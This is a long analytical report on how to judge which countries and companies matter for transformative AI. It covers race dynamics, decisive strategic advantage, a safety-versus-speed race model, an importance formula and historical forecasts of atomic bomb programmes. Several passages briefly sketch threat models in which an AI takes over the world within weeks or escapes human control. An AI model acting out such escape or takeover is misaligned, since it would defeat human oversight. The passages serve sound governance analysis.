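# Which countries matter in the development of transformative AI, and how to judge it

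## What an important actor is, and who needs to know

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or industry did. No AI system has done this yet. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build one that will, while other countries supply the chips, write rules or host talks about it. People who want the technology to turn out well can't work on all of these countries and companies at once, so they have to choose where to put their money and time. Their choice depends on who they think matters, though they often leave this unstated. A common shortcut is to assume that a country matters in proportion to its chance of building the technology first.

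### The basic terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In his short definition it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He thought this left a lot to individual judgement, so he added a longer version. AI meets the longer version if it fits any of these descriptions:

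- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and for about what a human worker costs, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

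Transformative AI is a lower bar than artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, or superintelligence, which means one that far exceeds people in nearly every field. A system that could read the scientific literature, think up hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it were very bad at most other things. So there is more than one kind of transformative AI, and the country that develops one kind first may not be the first to develop the others. Karnofsky put the chance that someone would develop at least one kind by 2036 at 10% or more, and stressed how uncertain he was.

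*Components of strategic clarity*, a draft on long-term AI governance, requires the effects of transformative AI to be extreme and practically irreversible, and includes existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as bad) in its definition. Karnofsky's definition, by contrast, is neutral about whether the change is good or bad, which makes it easier to ask who might build such a system without first settling how dangerous it would be.

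An actor is a government or company whose decisions can change how people build or use transformative AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint about why groups fail to coordinate, also counts universities and open-source communities, the loose networks of programmers who develop software in public. These groups do affect AI, but the narrower definition is more useful for deciding whom to approach. A government can sign a treaty and a company can cancel a product, but it is hard to say who would sign anything for an open-source community.

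The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date. A country's lag is the number of months by which its best model trails the frontier. If the world's leading model passes a test in January and a country's best model first passes it in September, the country's lag on that test is eight months. Its lag may well differ on another test.

Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run their models. It often comes up in policy discussions because governments can restrict access to it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, describes compute and security as the most commonly named levers over AI development, and suggests human expertise as a neglected one.

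### Why attention is scarce

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect what AI does to society. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of the field, includes institutions other than governments, so a company's internal safety policy counts as well as an act of parliament. Governance attention is the staff, money, research and diplomatic effort used to influence a particular actor. It is scarce, though nobody knows exactly how scarce.

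*China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and that under 10% of them are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. That would mean fewer than 100 people are working on what 80,000 Hours regards as one of the most important relationships in the field.

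Both figures are old. The current guide lists Chinese institutes as of 2026, but the estimates appear in the same words in an earlier version, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, first published in February 2022. The 10% is based on a small count from October 2021, when 80,000 Hours looked at the staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits. Three of the 60 people were working on China, which is 5%, and one more hire working on China would have made it nearly 7%. Neither organisation is Chinese, so the sample leaves out people working on the same problem at Chinese organisations. Both estimates are upper limits, so their product is also an upper limit, although 80,000 Hours calls it "around 100".

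*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a newer count of the whole field, but not of the people working on China. It estimates about 500 full-time equivalents in policy, governance and advocacy, across 49 organisations, and another 600 in technical research. The same analyst counted only 100 on the non-technical side in 2022, though some of the growth may come from including more organisations in the later dataset. The estimates are also rough, because the analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work and then made what the post describes as an intuitive guess.

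According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the combined total of 1,100 is probably too low because it covers only organisations that label their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people, including technical researchers, work on the most important risks from AI. For comparison, it puts the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, at 3,000 to 4,000 and that of the World Health Organization at more than 8,000.

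If the 5% from 2021 still held, the 500 people in the newer count would include 25 who work on China. I distrust that figure, but even if the true number were four times higher, it would be only 100 people.

Even fewer people think about which actors matter. Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) lists hard strategic questions, including how much it matters which country develops transformative AI first. He estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on such questions across all organisations with more than one employee.

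### Who has to make the judgement

Karnofsky was writing as a funder, who has to decide whether to back particular countries and companies or pay for cooperation between them. He thought the choice depends partly on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to do what its makers intend. Funders could pay to speed up the countries or laboratories most likely to use the technology wisely if there were good arguments that alignment won't be very hard, or pay for persuasion and measures that help rivals coordinate if there were good arguments that it will be. He thought a funder could usefully spend billions of dollars on making one outcome more likely, but only after gaining some confidence that the outcome was worth having. A funder who misjudges the actors could therefore spend that money helping the wrong one.

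Someone choosing a career decides whether to specialise in a country. For China, this can mean spending years learning the language and building contacts, and some of the effects are hard to undo. Preparing to influence one government may shut a person out of another. 80,000 Hours cites a warning from Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a long stay in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance.

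Diplomats decide whom to invite. British officials, for example, had to decide whether to invite China to their government's AI Safety Summit. China came, and 80,000 Hours lists both it and the United States among the 28 countries behind the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

Legislators decide how strict their country's safety laws should be. This is difficult because, according to 80,000 Hours, a country that takes precautions bears all the downsides, such as slower progress, while the rest of the world shares the benefits. Those downsides seem larger when the nearest foreign competitor seems closer. Legislators who believe a rival is a month behind will see every proposed rule as helping that rival, but they may vote differently if they believe the gap is two years.

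### Three questions inside one

"How important is this country?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can point in different directions.

A country's importance can mean how capable it is in terms of its models, researchers and compute. The lag is one way to measure this.

Importance can also mean how much the country could change the outcome. Karnofsky (2016) judges the importance of a cause by how many people it affects and how deeply. The same test works for an actor if we apply it to the actor's decisions and ask what would happen if that government or company chose differently. A capable country may change little if another would do the same thing a few weeks later. If those in the lead can't proceed without the consent of a country that has no notable models, that country may change a great deal.

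It can also mean how much good one more person would do by working on that actor. That depends on how many people are already doing so, whether the actor can be influenced, and who the extra person is. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, similarly distinguishes an actor's levers over AI from the pathways by which others might influence how the actor uses them. A government may have a very large lever but no pathway for outsiders to influence its use.

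The 80,000 Hours guide to China shows how much these answers can differ. On capability, it cites an estimate that the Chinese government spends the same order of magnitude on AI research as the American government. On the outcome, it argues that safe development may require coordination on an unprecedented scale, and that AI could be one of the most important parts of the relationship between China and the United States. It concludes that, all else equal, one more person in the field would have a large effect because so few people work in it.

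All else may not be equal, and the guide is candid about it. For one person to make a large difference, four things have to hold:

- The person is in a position to influence key decisions when they come up.
- The person has the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction.
- AI turns out to have major upsides or downsides.
- The coordination problem is one that people can solve, but that would not have solved itself.

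80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four will hold, and expects the median person on this path to have little impact. It still recommends the path for some people because the impact could be very large if all four do. It also warns that a person acting alone on a mistaken view could do damage. So a country can score high on capability and on influence over the outcome even though one more person's career would most likely achieve almost nothing, or even do slight harm.

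Which country to work on also depends on the person. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that most US federal government jobs require American citizenship. Chinese citizenship matters most in roles that work closely with the Chinese government. So an American lawyer and a Chinese engineer could agree about which country matters more and still be right to work on different ones.

People make mistakes when they treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. China having strong models doesn't by itself mean more people should work on China, because those people may not be able to change anything. Similarly, if nobody works on a country, that makes an extra person's work more valuable only if the work can achieve something, which depends partly on whether the country can affect the outcome.

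### Five routes to importance

A government or company can change the outcome of AI development in at least five ways, and several may be open to it at once. Only one of them requires it to win a race. People often judge an actor's importance by its capability alone, perhaps because capability is the easiest factor to measure.

1. Building first. The actor develops transformative AI before anyone else, and so makes the earliest decisions about what to do with it and what precautions to take.
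2. Following closely. The actor trails by a short enough lag that the leader has to take it into account. It may push the leader to hurry, or build the same technology soon afterwards with less care.
3. Controlling an input. Developers need something that only a few suppliers can provide, such as a kind of chip or the machines that make it, and the actor can withhold it or attach conditions.
4. Setting rules for a market. Companies want to sell to the actor's citizens and so follow its laws, and they may find it simpler to follow them everywhere.
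5. Supplying expertise or a meeting place. The actor trains the researchers, tests the models, or hosts talks between rivals who would otherwise not be in the same room.

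## The argument that importance depends on building the technology first

People who treat the likely winner of an AI race as the most important actor rarely spell out why. Their reasoning seems to have three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first actor to build transformative AI gains a large and lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. That actor decides how to make the system and what to use it for.
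3. Outsiders can influence those decisions mainly through the builder's own government or company.
4. So an actor's importance depends on its chance of building transformative AI first.

The first-builder argument implies that a country with an 80% chance of being first is four times as important as one with a 20% chance. That doesn't quite follow from its three premises, because it also requires that work aimed at one builder do about as much good as work aimed at another. If the most likely winner ignored all outside advice and a less likely one listened, the less likely winner could matter more even if all three premises were true.

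In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky asked the closely related question of how much we should value transformative AI arising first in one country rather than another. He thought the answer would depend on how competent each government is and how likely it is to understand and reduce catastrophic risks. It would also depend on each country's odds of being first, how much immigration rules, subsidies for chip factories or export controls could change those odds, and whether alignment methods developed in one country would be used in another.

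With a good answer, funders could put money and staff into building up the AI field in one country, campaigning to slow it down, or helping companies that have particular qualities. Karnofsky also allowed for a future in which several countries develop the technology gradually and at the same time, so that no country is first in any way that matters.

Karnofsky's colleagues Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith led an attempt at Open Philanthropy to answer the question with a rough spreadsheet. It modelled each country's odds of a decisive lead, how various interventions would change those odds, and how likely good and bad outcomes would be if a given country had the lead. Karnofsky described the result as hard to follow and probably brittle, and thought people would be right to mock it if the team relied on it, in that form, for a high-stakes decision. The team was instead using it to look for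 conclusions that held up under many different assumptions.

### Whether a lead lasts

The strongest version of the first premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Below, "decisive advantage" has a slightly weaker meaning, a lead large enough for its holder to prevent others from catching up or resisting. The advantage required under either definition changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

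Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises Bostrom's chapter on the subject. In his historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether a gap like that is decisive depends on how fast the technology improves. If two projects follow the same path three months apart, the leader is about 19% more capable when capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month. So a rival could begin its own rapid improvement before the leader had finished and still be hopelessly behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

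Factors other than speed also affect the gap between the leader and its rivals. The gap will shrink if ideas leak out, or if a government regulates the leader or seizes its gains. It will grow if a large enough lead makes it easier to stay ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied this argument to countries in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake.

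Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's post, thought a small group was unlikely to get such an advantage. New technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group normally sells or leases its invention, because the invention is worth more when more people use it. If it doesn't, the rest of the world out-researches it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he found conceivable but unlikely.

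This objection is much weaker against a country than against a company. A country that produced a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its productivity to match all other countries combined, if theirs stayed the same. A large coalition would need a smaller increase. So although Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory will rule the world, it gives little reason to doubt that the United States or China could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

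Others have doubted that even a country could gain a decisive advantage, because rivals trade with the leader, steal from it and band together against it. Daniel Kokotajlo argues against that view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argues that the leader can keep its discoveries to itself while learning from everyone else's, and so extend its lead without any sudden jump in progress.

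A large lead may also be less useful than it sounds. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- Some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the country that has it.
- The United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment.
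- Trying to build it is the best American option even after rivals respond.

Mateusz mostly attacks the third claim. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it failed to get what it wanted in any of those countries. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently driven off everyone who tried to make contact.

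The island is not a good example, because no industrialised country stands to gain much from it. Mateusz concedes that this may explain why nobody has tried harder. The wars are better evidence, but they were attempts at something difficult, which was to choose another country's government without greater losses than voters would accept. An AI leader that only wanted to stop a rival from building a similar system might have an easier job, because it could destroy data centres without having to govern anybody.

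The country that built the technology first would still have to be willing to use force to stop its rivals from building it too. Mateusz notes that the United States didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to keep a weapon out of a rival's hands, and he expects it would be just as reluctant to attack China over AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses much more concern about superintelligence than Mateusz does about a decisive American victory, but it also lists turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for an American national project. The first premise assumes that building the system first would make the lead permanent, but that is a separate achievement.

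Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks more than one country can gain a lot from AI, but doubts that being first would bring a permanent advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that the race has no finish line, because AI improves continuously in many different ways and no single threshold makes whoever crosses it all-powerful. He also argues that competitors can copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. He cites data from Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between models, showing that the most used model changed nearly every month in 2025. He thinks that even if the United States built superintelligence first, its advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it was prepared to launch an all-out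 attack with an untested system.

Graylin is probably right about the AI products that people buy today. But users switching models every month is weak evidence about a system that can do AI research, because the leader could use that system to build the next one faster. Even a competition with no finish line can reach a point after which the others can't catch up. His argument does show that "first" needs a definition before we can measure the chance of being first, as the conclusion requires. If three companies release similar systems over six weeks and each is best at something different, it isn't clear which of them was first.

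### Invention and spread

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a different reason for thinking that people overrate being first. He studies general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are useful in many industries. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding, 2024), he disputes the standard account of how such technologies make countries powerful. According to that account, new technologies have most of their effect early, and a country gets ahead if it has the right institutions to monopolise innovation in a few fast-growing industries before others learn to do the same.

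Ding thinks the effect comes later and favours the country that spreads the technology through its whole economy. His example, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, is the British Industrial Revolution. He gives more credit to iron machine-making and mechanisation, which spread slowly through many British industries, than to cotton, the exciting new industry that people usually think of. He argues that this gradual spread was the reason Britain industrialised faster than the Netherlands and France. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) also describes the central claim of Ding's book as being that broad adoption drives long-run growth and determines which nations rise.

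If AI works like this, the measure of a country's importance should be how many of its engineers, hospitals and small manufacturers can use transformative AI, not its chance of inventing it. This doesn't necessarily favour the country that is behind in invention. Ding and Graylin agree that adoption matters more than invention, but they disagree about which country is ahead at it. The Wire China, introducing another interview with Ding, reports his view that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Graylin thinks China is concentrating on adoption, with cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, while the United States pursues superintelligence.

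Graylin makes a similar point about armies, which can't use a model until they have tested and certified it, trained people to work with it and adapted their plans. He says certification for American national security work can take more than 12 months. He also mentions reports that planners of recent American operations against Iran relied on a model that was 20 months old. If a country takes a year to put a new model into service and its rival takes a month, inventing the model eleven months earlier doesn't let the first country use it any sooner than its rival.

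There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Ding's theory to AI. First, it explains changes in economic power that took decades, partly because people had to build the machines and learn how to use them. An AI system that could do much of that work itself might spread faster, or give its owner an advantage before it spread. Second, other outcomes matter besides economic power. If a badly designed system escapes human control, or helps someone make a biological weapon, it could do terrible harm even if it had never raised productivity. Ding's theory is therefore a stronger objection to the first premise when "advantage" means prosperity than when it means a military lead or the power to cause a disaster.

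### What rivals do to the builder's precautions

The second premise is that the builder decides how to make the system and what to use it for. This is true in the sense that somebody in the winning project makes those choices, but other actors may largely determine which choices that person is willing to make.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so skimping on safety helps a team win.

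The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. This means a team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. The easiest case is the one where nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. Suppose there are n teams and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the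 cost balance when

s = µ/(en).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise they cut corners, and they cut more when there are more teams, when the teams dislike each other more, or when skill matters less relative to risk-taking (a low µ).

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting µ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

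| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As expected, less enmity makes the world safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but in the model extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Surprisingly, the teams are always safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself.

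The last column is the most relevant to judging importance. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but how careful it is depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. If Δ is the gap between the two teams' capabilities, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 20% if the gap is 0.8 and 70% if it is 0.3. The second team has no chance of being first in either case, so its importance would be zero under the first-builder argument, even though a change in its capability could more than triple the risk.

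Under the same formula, outsiders could lower the chance of disaster by reducing enmity. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance would fall from 70% to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects, all of which involve the rival as well as the likely winner.

The numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of µ or e for real countries, and real teams can negotiate, change their minds or improve halfway through. The result about knowledge is especially fragile because the model assumes that teams that know nothing make no systematic errors about their rivals, whereas real governments may. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper, cites work by Stafford and colleagues showing that an actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, which makes the race riskier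 than if it had known the truth.

The builder may not decide what happens after the race either. Grace distinguishes between the people who make an AI and the people who control what it does. A company might sell adapted versions to a range of organisations, each with its own aims. In a sense its AI would have taken over the world, but it would be acting for a large part of society. A government might also seize the project before it was finished, as Bostrom thought large powers might if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. Knowing which company is likely to be first therefore only partly answers the question of who will make the decisions.

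### Who else can reach the builder

According to the third premise, outsiders have to work mainly through the builder's own government or company. Those are the obvious places to start, since a company's directors can delay a release and its government can order them to. But the builder also responds to other people, some of whom have considerable power over it.

In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recommended that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain and block its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. This is a plan for winning a race, but it gives important roles to countries that have no chance of winning one themselves. The plan could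 fail if a country that makes the equipment refused to join.

Rivals can interfere more directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect other states to sabotage its project. The threat alone might be enough to slow everyone down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that this deterrence is stable only if countries can see each other's projects well and damage them. Both conditions probably hold while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they may not last. Mateusz has doubts about the sabotage itself. Stuxnet, the best-known example of such an attack, took years to prepare and targeted Iran, which has fewer and less well-trained technical staff than China.

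The first and third premises are also in tension. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and want to survive. It argues that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because a rival that shares them has good reason to fear losing and may prefer a war. So the more an American official believes the first premise, the more seriously that official should take China's reactions, even if China is unlikely to be first.

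Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Graylin makes a similar argument, though he thinks the military side of the competition may be closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If it is a trust dilemma, the side that is behind can change what the leader does by giving it good reason to expect restraint. A supplier or a neutral country can do the same by helping the two sides check on each other.

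### A formula for importance

The first-builder argument counts what an actor does if it wins. The objections to its second and third premises are mostly about what the actor does to somebody else who wins. None of the works above puts the two together in a formula, so the one below is this report's own:

importance of i = P(i first) × D(i) + the sum, over every other actor j, of P(j first) × D(i on j)

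P(i first) is the chance that actor i builds transformative AI first. D(i) is how many percentage points governance working through i could add to the chance that things go well if i is first. D(i on j) is how many percentage points it could add if j is first. If every D(i) is the same and no actor can affect another's project, an actor's importance is proportional to its chance of being first, as the first-builder argument claims.

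In a hypothetical race between three actors, A leads with an 80% chance of being first, B follows with 18%, and C has only 2% but makes something that both A and B need. Governance working through any of them could shift that actor's own project by 10 points. A and B could shift each other's projects by 2 points, perhaps by agreeing to slow down. C could shift either of their projects by 3 points by attaching safety conditions to what it sells. For simplicity, A and B have no effect on C's project.

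For A, the calculation is 0.80 × 10 for its own project and 0.18 × 2 for its effect on B's, which comes to 8.36. For B it is 0.18 × 10 plus 0.80 × 2, or 3.40. For C it is 0.02 × 10 plus 0.98 × 3, or 3.14.

| Actor | Chance of being first | Importance through its own project | Importance through others' projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 8.00 | 0.36 | 8.36 |
| B | 18% | 1.80 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
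| C | 2% | 0.20 | 2.94 | 3.14 |

If we counted only the chance of being first, A, B and C would score 8, 1.8 and 0.2, making A 40 times as important as C. On the full sum, A is less than three times as important as C. The order is the same either way, but someone who counted only the chance of being first would probably ignore C, which matters nearly as much as B.

Even the order could easily change. If C could shift the others' projects by 4 points instead of 3, its score would rise to 4.12 and it would overtake B. If it could shift them by only 1 point, perhaps because A and B could buy the same thing elsewhere, its score would drop to 1.18. If A's government and companies were so hard to influence that working through them could shift A's project by only 3 points, A would score 2.76 and come last, despite its 80% chance of being first.

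These inputs are invented, and real ones would be guesses. P is easier to guess than D, since forecasters can at least argue about dates and benchmarks, while D depends on what a government would do under pressure it has never faced. Adding up the scores of several actors would also be a mistake. If A's legislators and C's exporters would both insist on the same safety test, the sum would count the benefit of that test twice.

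The formula also leaves out attempts to change which country is first. Karnofsky's question about countries A and B was about such attempts, and their value has to be calculated separately. If the outcome would be 20 points better with A first than with B first, moving 5 percentage points of probability from B to A would improve the expected outcome by 1 point. Some policies, such as export controls, might lower B's chance of being first but also make B less willing to agree to anything. The gain from the first effect then has to outweigh the loss from the second.

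If Ding or Graylin is right, we should replace P, each actor's chance of being first. We could instead use the share of the world's important AI systems that each actor will build or run. We would still need the second half of the formula, because a country that runs few systems may supply or regulate the countries that run many.

### When second place matters

An actor in second place can also matter by building its own transformative AI before the leader has made its lead permanent. It can do this if its lag is shorter than the time the leader needs to lock in its advantage.

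Suppose the follower builds transformative AI eight months after the leader. If the leader needs 12 months after building the technology to make its lead permanent, the follower arrives with four months to spare. Two actors then have transformative AI, and it matters a great deal whether the second one is careful, so somebody ought to be working on the safety of its system. If the leader needs only three months, the follower arrives five months too late, and its system may never have any effect. The follower's lag and its chance of being first are the same in both cases.

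A follower that builds the technology before the leader attacks may still be too late, because it also has to turn its system into a defence. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one AI power will emerge or several, builds its models around three quantities: the time an attacker needs to develop an attack, the time a defender needs to develop a defence, and the defender's lag behind the attacker. The defender is safe if its lag and its defence time add up to less than the attack time. If the lag is eight months and the attack takes 12, a follower that needs two months to prepare a defence will be ready in month 10, but one that needs six months will be ready in month 14, two months too late.

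Nobody knows how long locking in a lead would take. Karnofsky sketched several possibilities in his 2022 research questions. In the fastest, an AI takes weeks or less to go from not very capable to able to take over the world, and even a small organisation with a small head start could end up being almost all that matters. In a slower one, the change takes five to ten years, and a few companies or a single country could still have a self-reinforcing head start. In the slowest, people see clear signs more than a decade before any point of no return, and the major countries stay fairly close to each other. A lag of eight months would therefore be decisive in the fastest case but would matter little in the slowest.

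The lag that matters is also the one when the technology is built, which may differ from today's. A follower that stole the leader's trained model could cut its lag to almost nothing overnight. If AI had started to speed up the leader's own research, an eight-month lag might grow to two years.

If the leader can lock in its advantage within three months, the follower has to use whatever influence it has before the leader finishes. It might threaten sabotage, or offer to slow down if the leader does. It might also unintentionally frighten the leader into skipping a safety test.

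## Three earlier judgements about who would be first: Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

In the 1940s governments had to guess who would be first to build an atomic bomb, and in the 1980s who would be first to build intelligent computers. We know how those races ended. American scientists believed Germany was ahead of them on the bomb when German work had nearly stalled. American intelligence then expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In the 1980s Western governments spent heavily to keep up with a Japanese computer project that missed most of its aims.

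### Germany's atomic bomb

There were good reasons to fear a German bomb at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives a bomb its energy, in December 1938. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the German government started a secret uranium programme the following April and banned uranium exports. In 1940 its army captured a good supply of uranium in Belgium and, in Norway, the world's largest heavy water plant. Heavy water is useful in a reactor because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split more atoms. By October 1940 the physicist Werner Heisenberg was running reactor experiments comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York.

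The Allies knew about the uranium and the heavy water, but hardly anything about what German scientists had done with them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Americans therefore assumed that Germany's best people were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry.

The German work went wrong early. In January 1941 the physicist Walter Bothe made a mistake about graphite, so German scientists ruled it out as a much cheaper substitute for heavy water. British scientists also got graphite wrong, but the Americans corrected them (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Soviet physicists had published the right answer in *Physical Review* in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. By the middle of 1941 German researchers doubted that any nuclear weapon was feasible, and they made little progress from 1942 onwards.

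By contrast, American spending rose from $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to more than 100 times as much in the three years after, by Ord's count. At its peak the Manhattan Project, as the American programme became known, took 0.4% of GDP and employed about 125,000 people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes fear of a Nazi bomb as the key motive for most of the scientists who pressed for the project. But that fear wasn't the only cause. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led only to a badly run committee. Large-scale funding came after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was practical and one of their colleagues had flown to America to ask why nobody had answered their report.

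The Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German programme, considering how much they were spending. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over atomic intelligence only in the summer of 1943 (Houghton 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). A team code-named Alsos then followed the Allied armies across Europe, looking for laboratories, papers and physicists. In late November 1944 it found strong evidence at the University of Strasbourg that the Germans hadn't got beyond research and development. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test (quoted in U.S. Army, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

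In April 1945 Alsos reached the village of Haigerloch and found what NIST, the American standards agency, describes as a failed reactor experiment. German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi had done so in December 1942, so they were at least 29 months behind on that step when Germany surrendered. Heisenberg was almost certainly not on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, though the CIA historian Donald Steury says in passing that he was in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Ord thinks the Germans came very close to a working reactor in February 1945, but they would still have had to produce plutonium, extract it and design a weapon.

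Houghton gives Groves's intelligence organisation much of the credit for discovering the truth. Three reviewers of his later book, in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, are unpersuaded, and one argues that the Americans could be confident only once they had access to German scientists. If that is right, the Americans could not be sure until Allied troops reached those scientists, and by then they had already spent much of the money. They spent 51% of the programme's total cost in 1944 alone.

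The news from Strasbourg didn't stop the project either. The United States tested its bomb two months after Germany surrendered, then used it against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

From about 1942, Germany had almost no chance of being first, but it still greatly affected when the world got nuclear weapons. Most of its importance in the previous section's formula would come from its effect on another country's project. That effect depended on what Americans believed about Germany, so a reliable report from Berlin in 1942 might have affected that project more than anything German physicists did that year.

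The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when officials believed the Soviet Union had a large lead in intercontinental missiles, known as the "missile gap". By 1961 American intelligence could find only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in service. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American sprint to close the supposed gap hastened the arrival of these weapons. It also argues that officials had sidelined dissenting opinions from the Army and Navy that turned out to be right.

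### The Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, American officials wanted to know how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects many of the answers they got.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
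| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the later date |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
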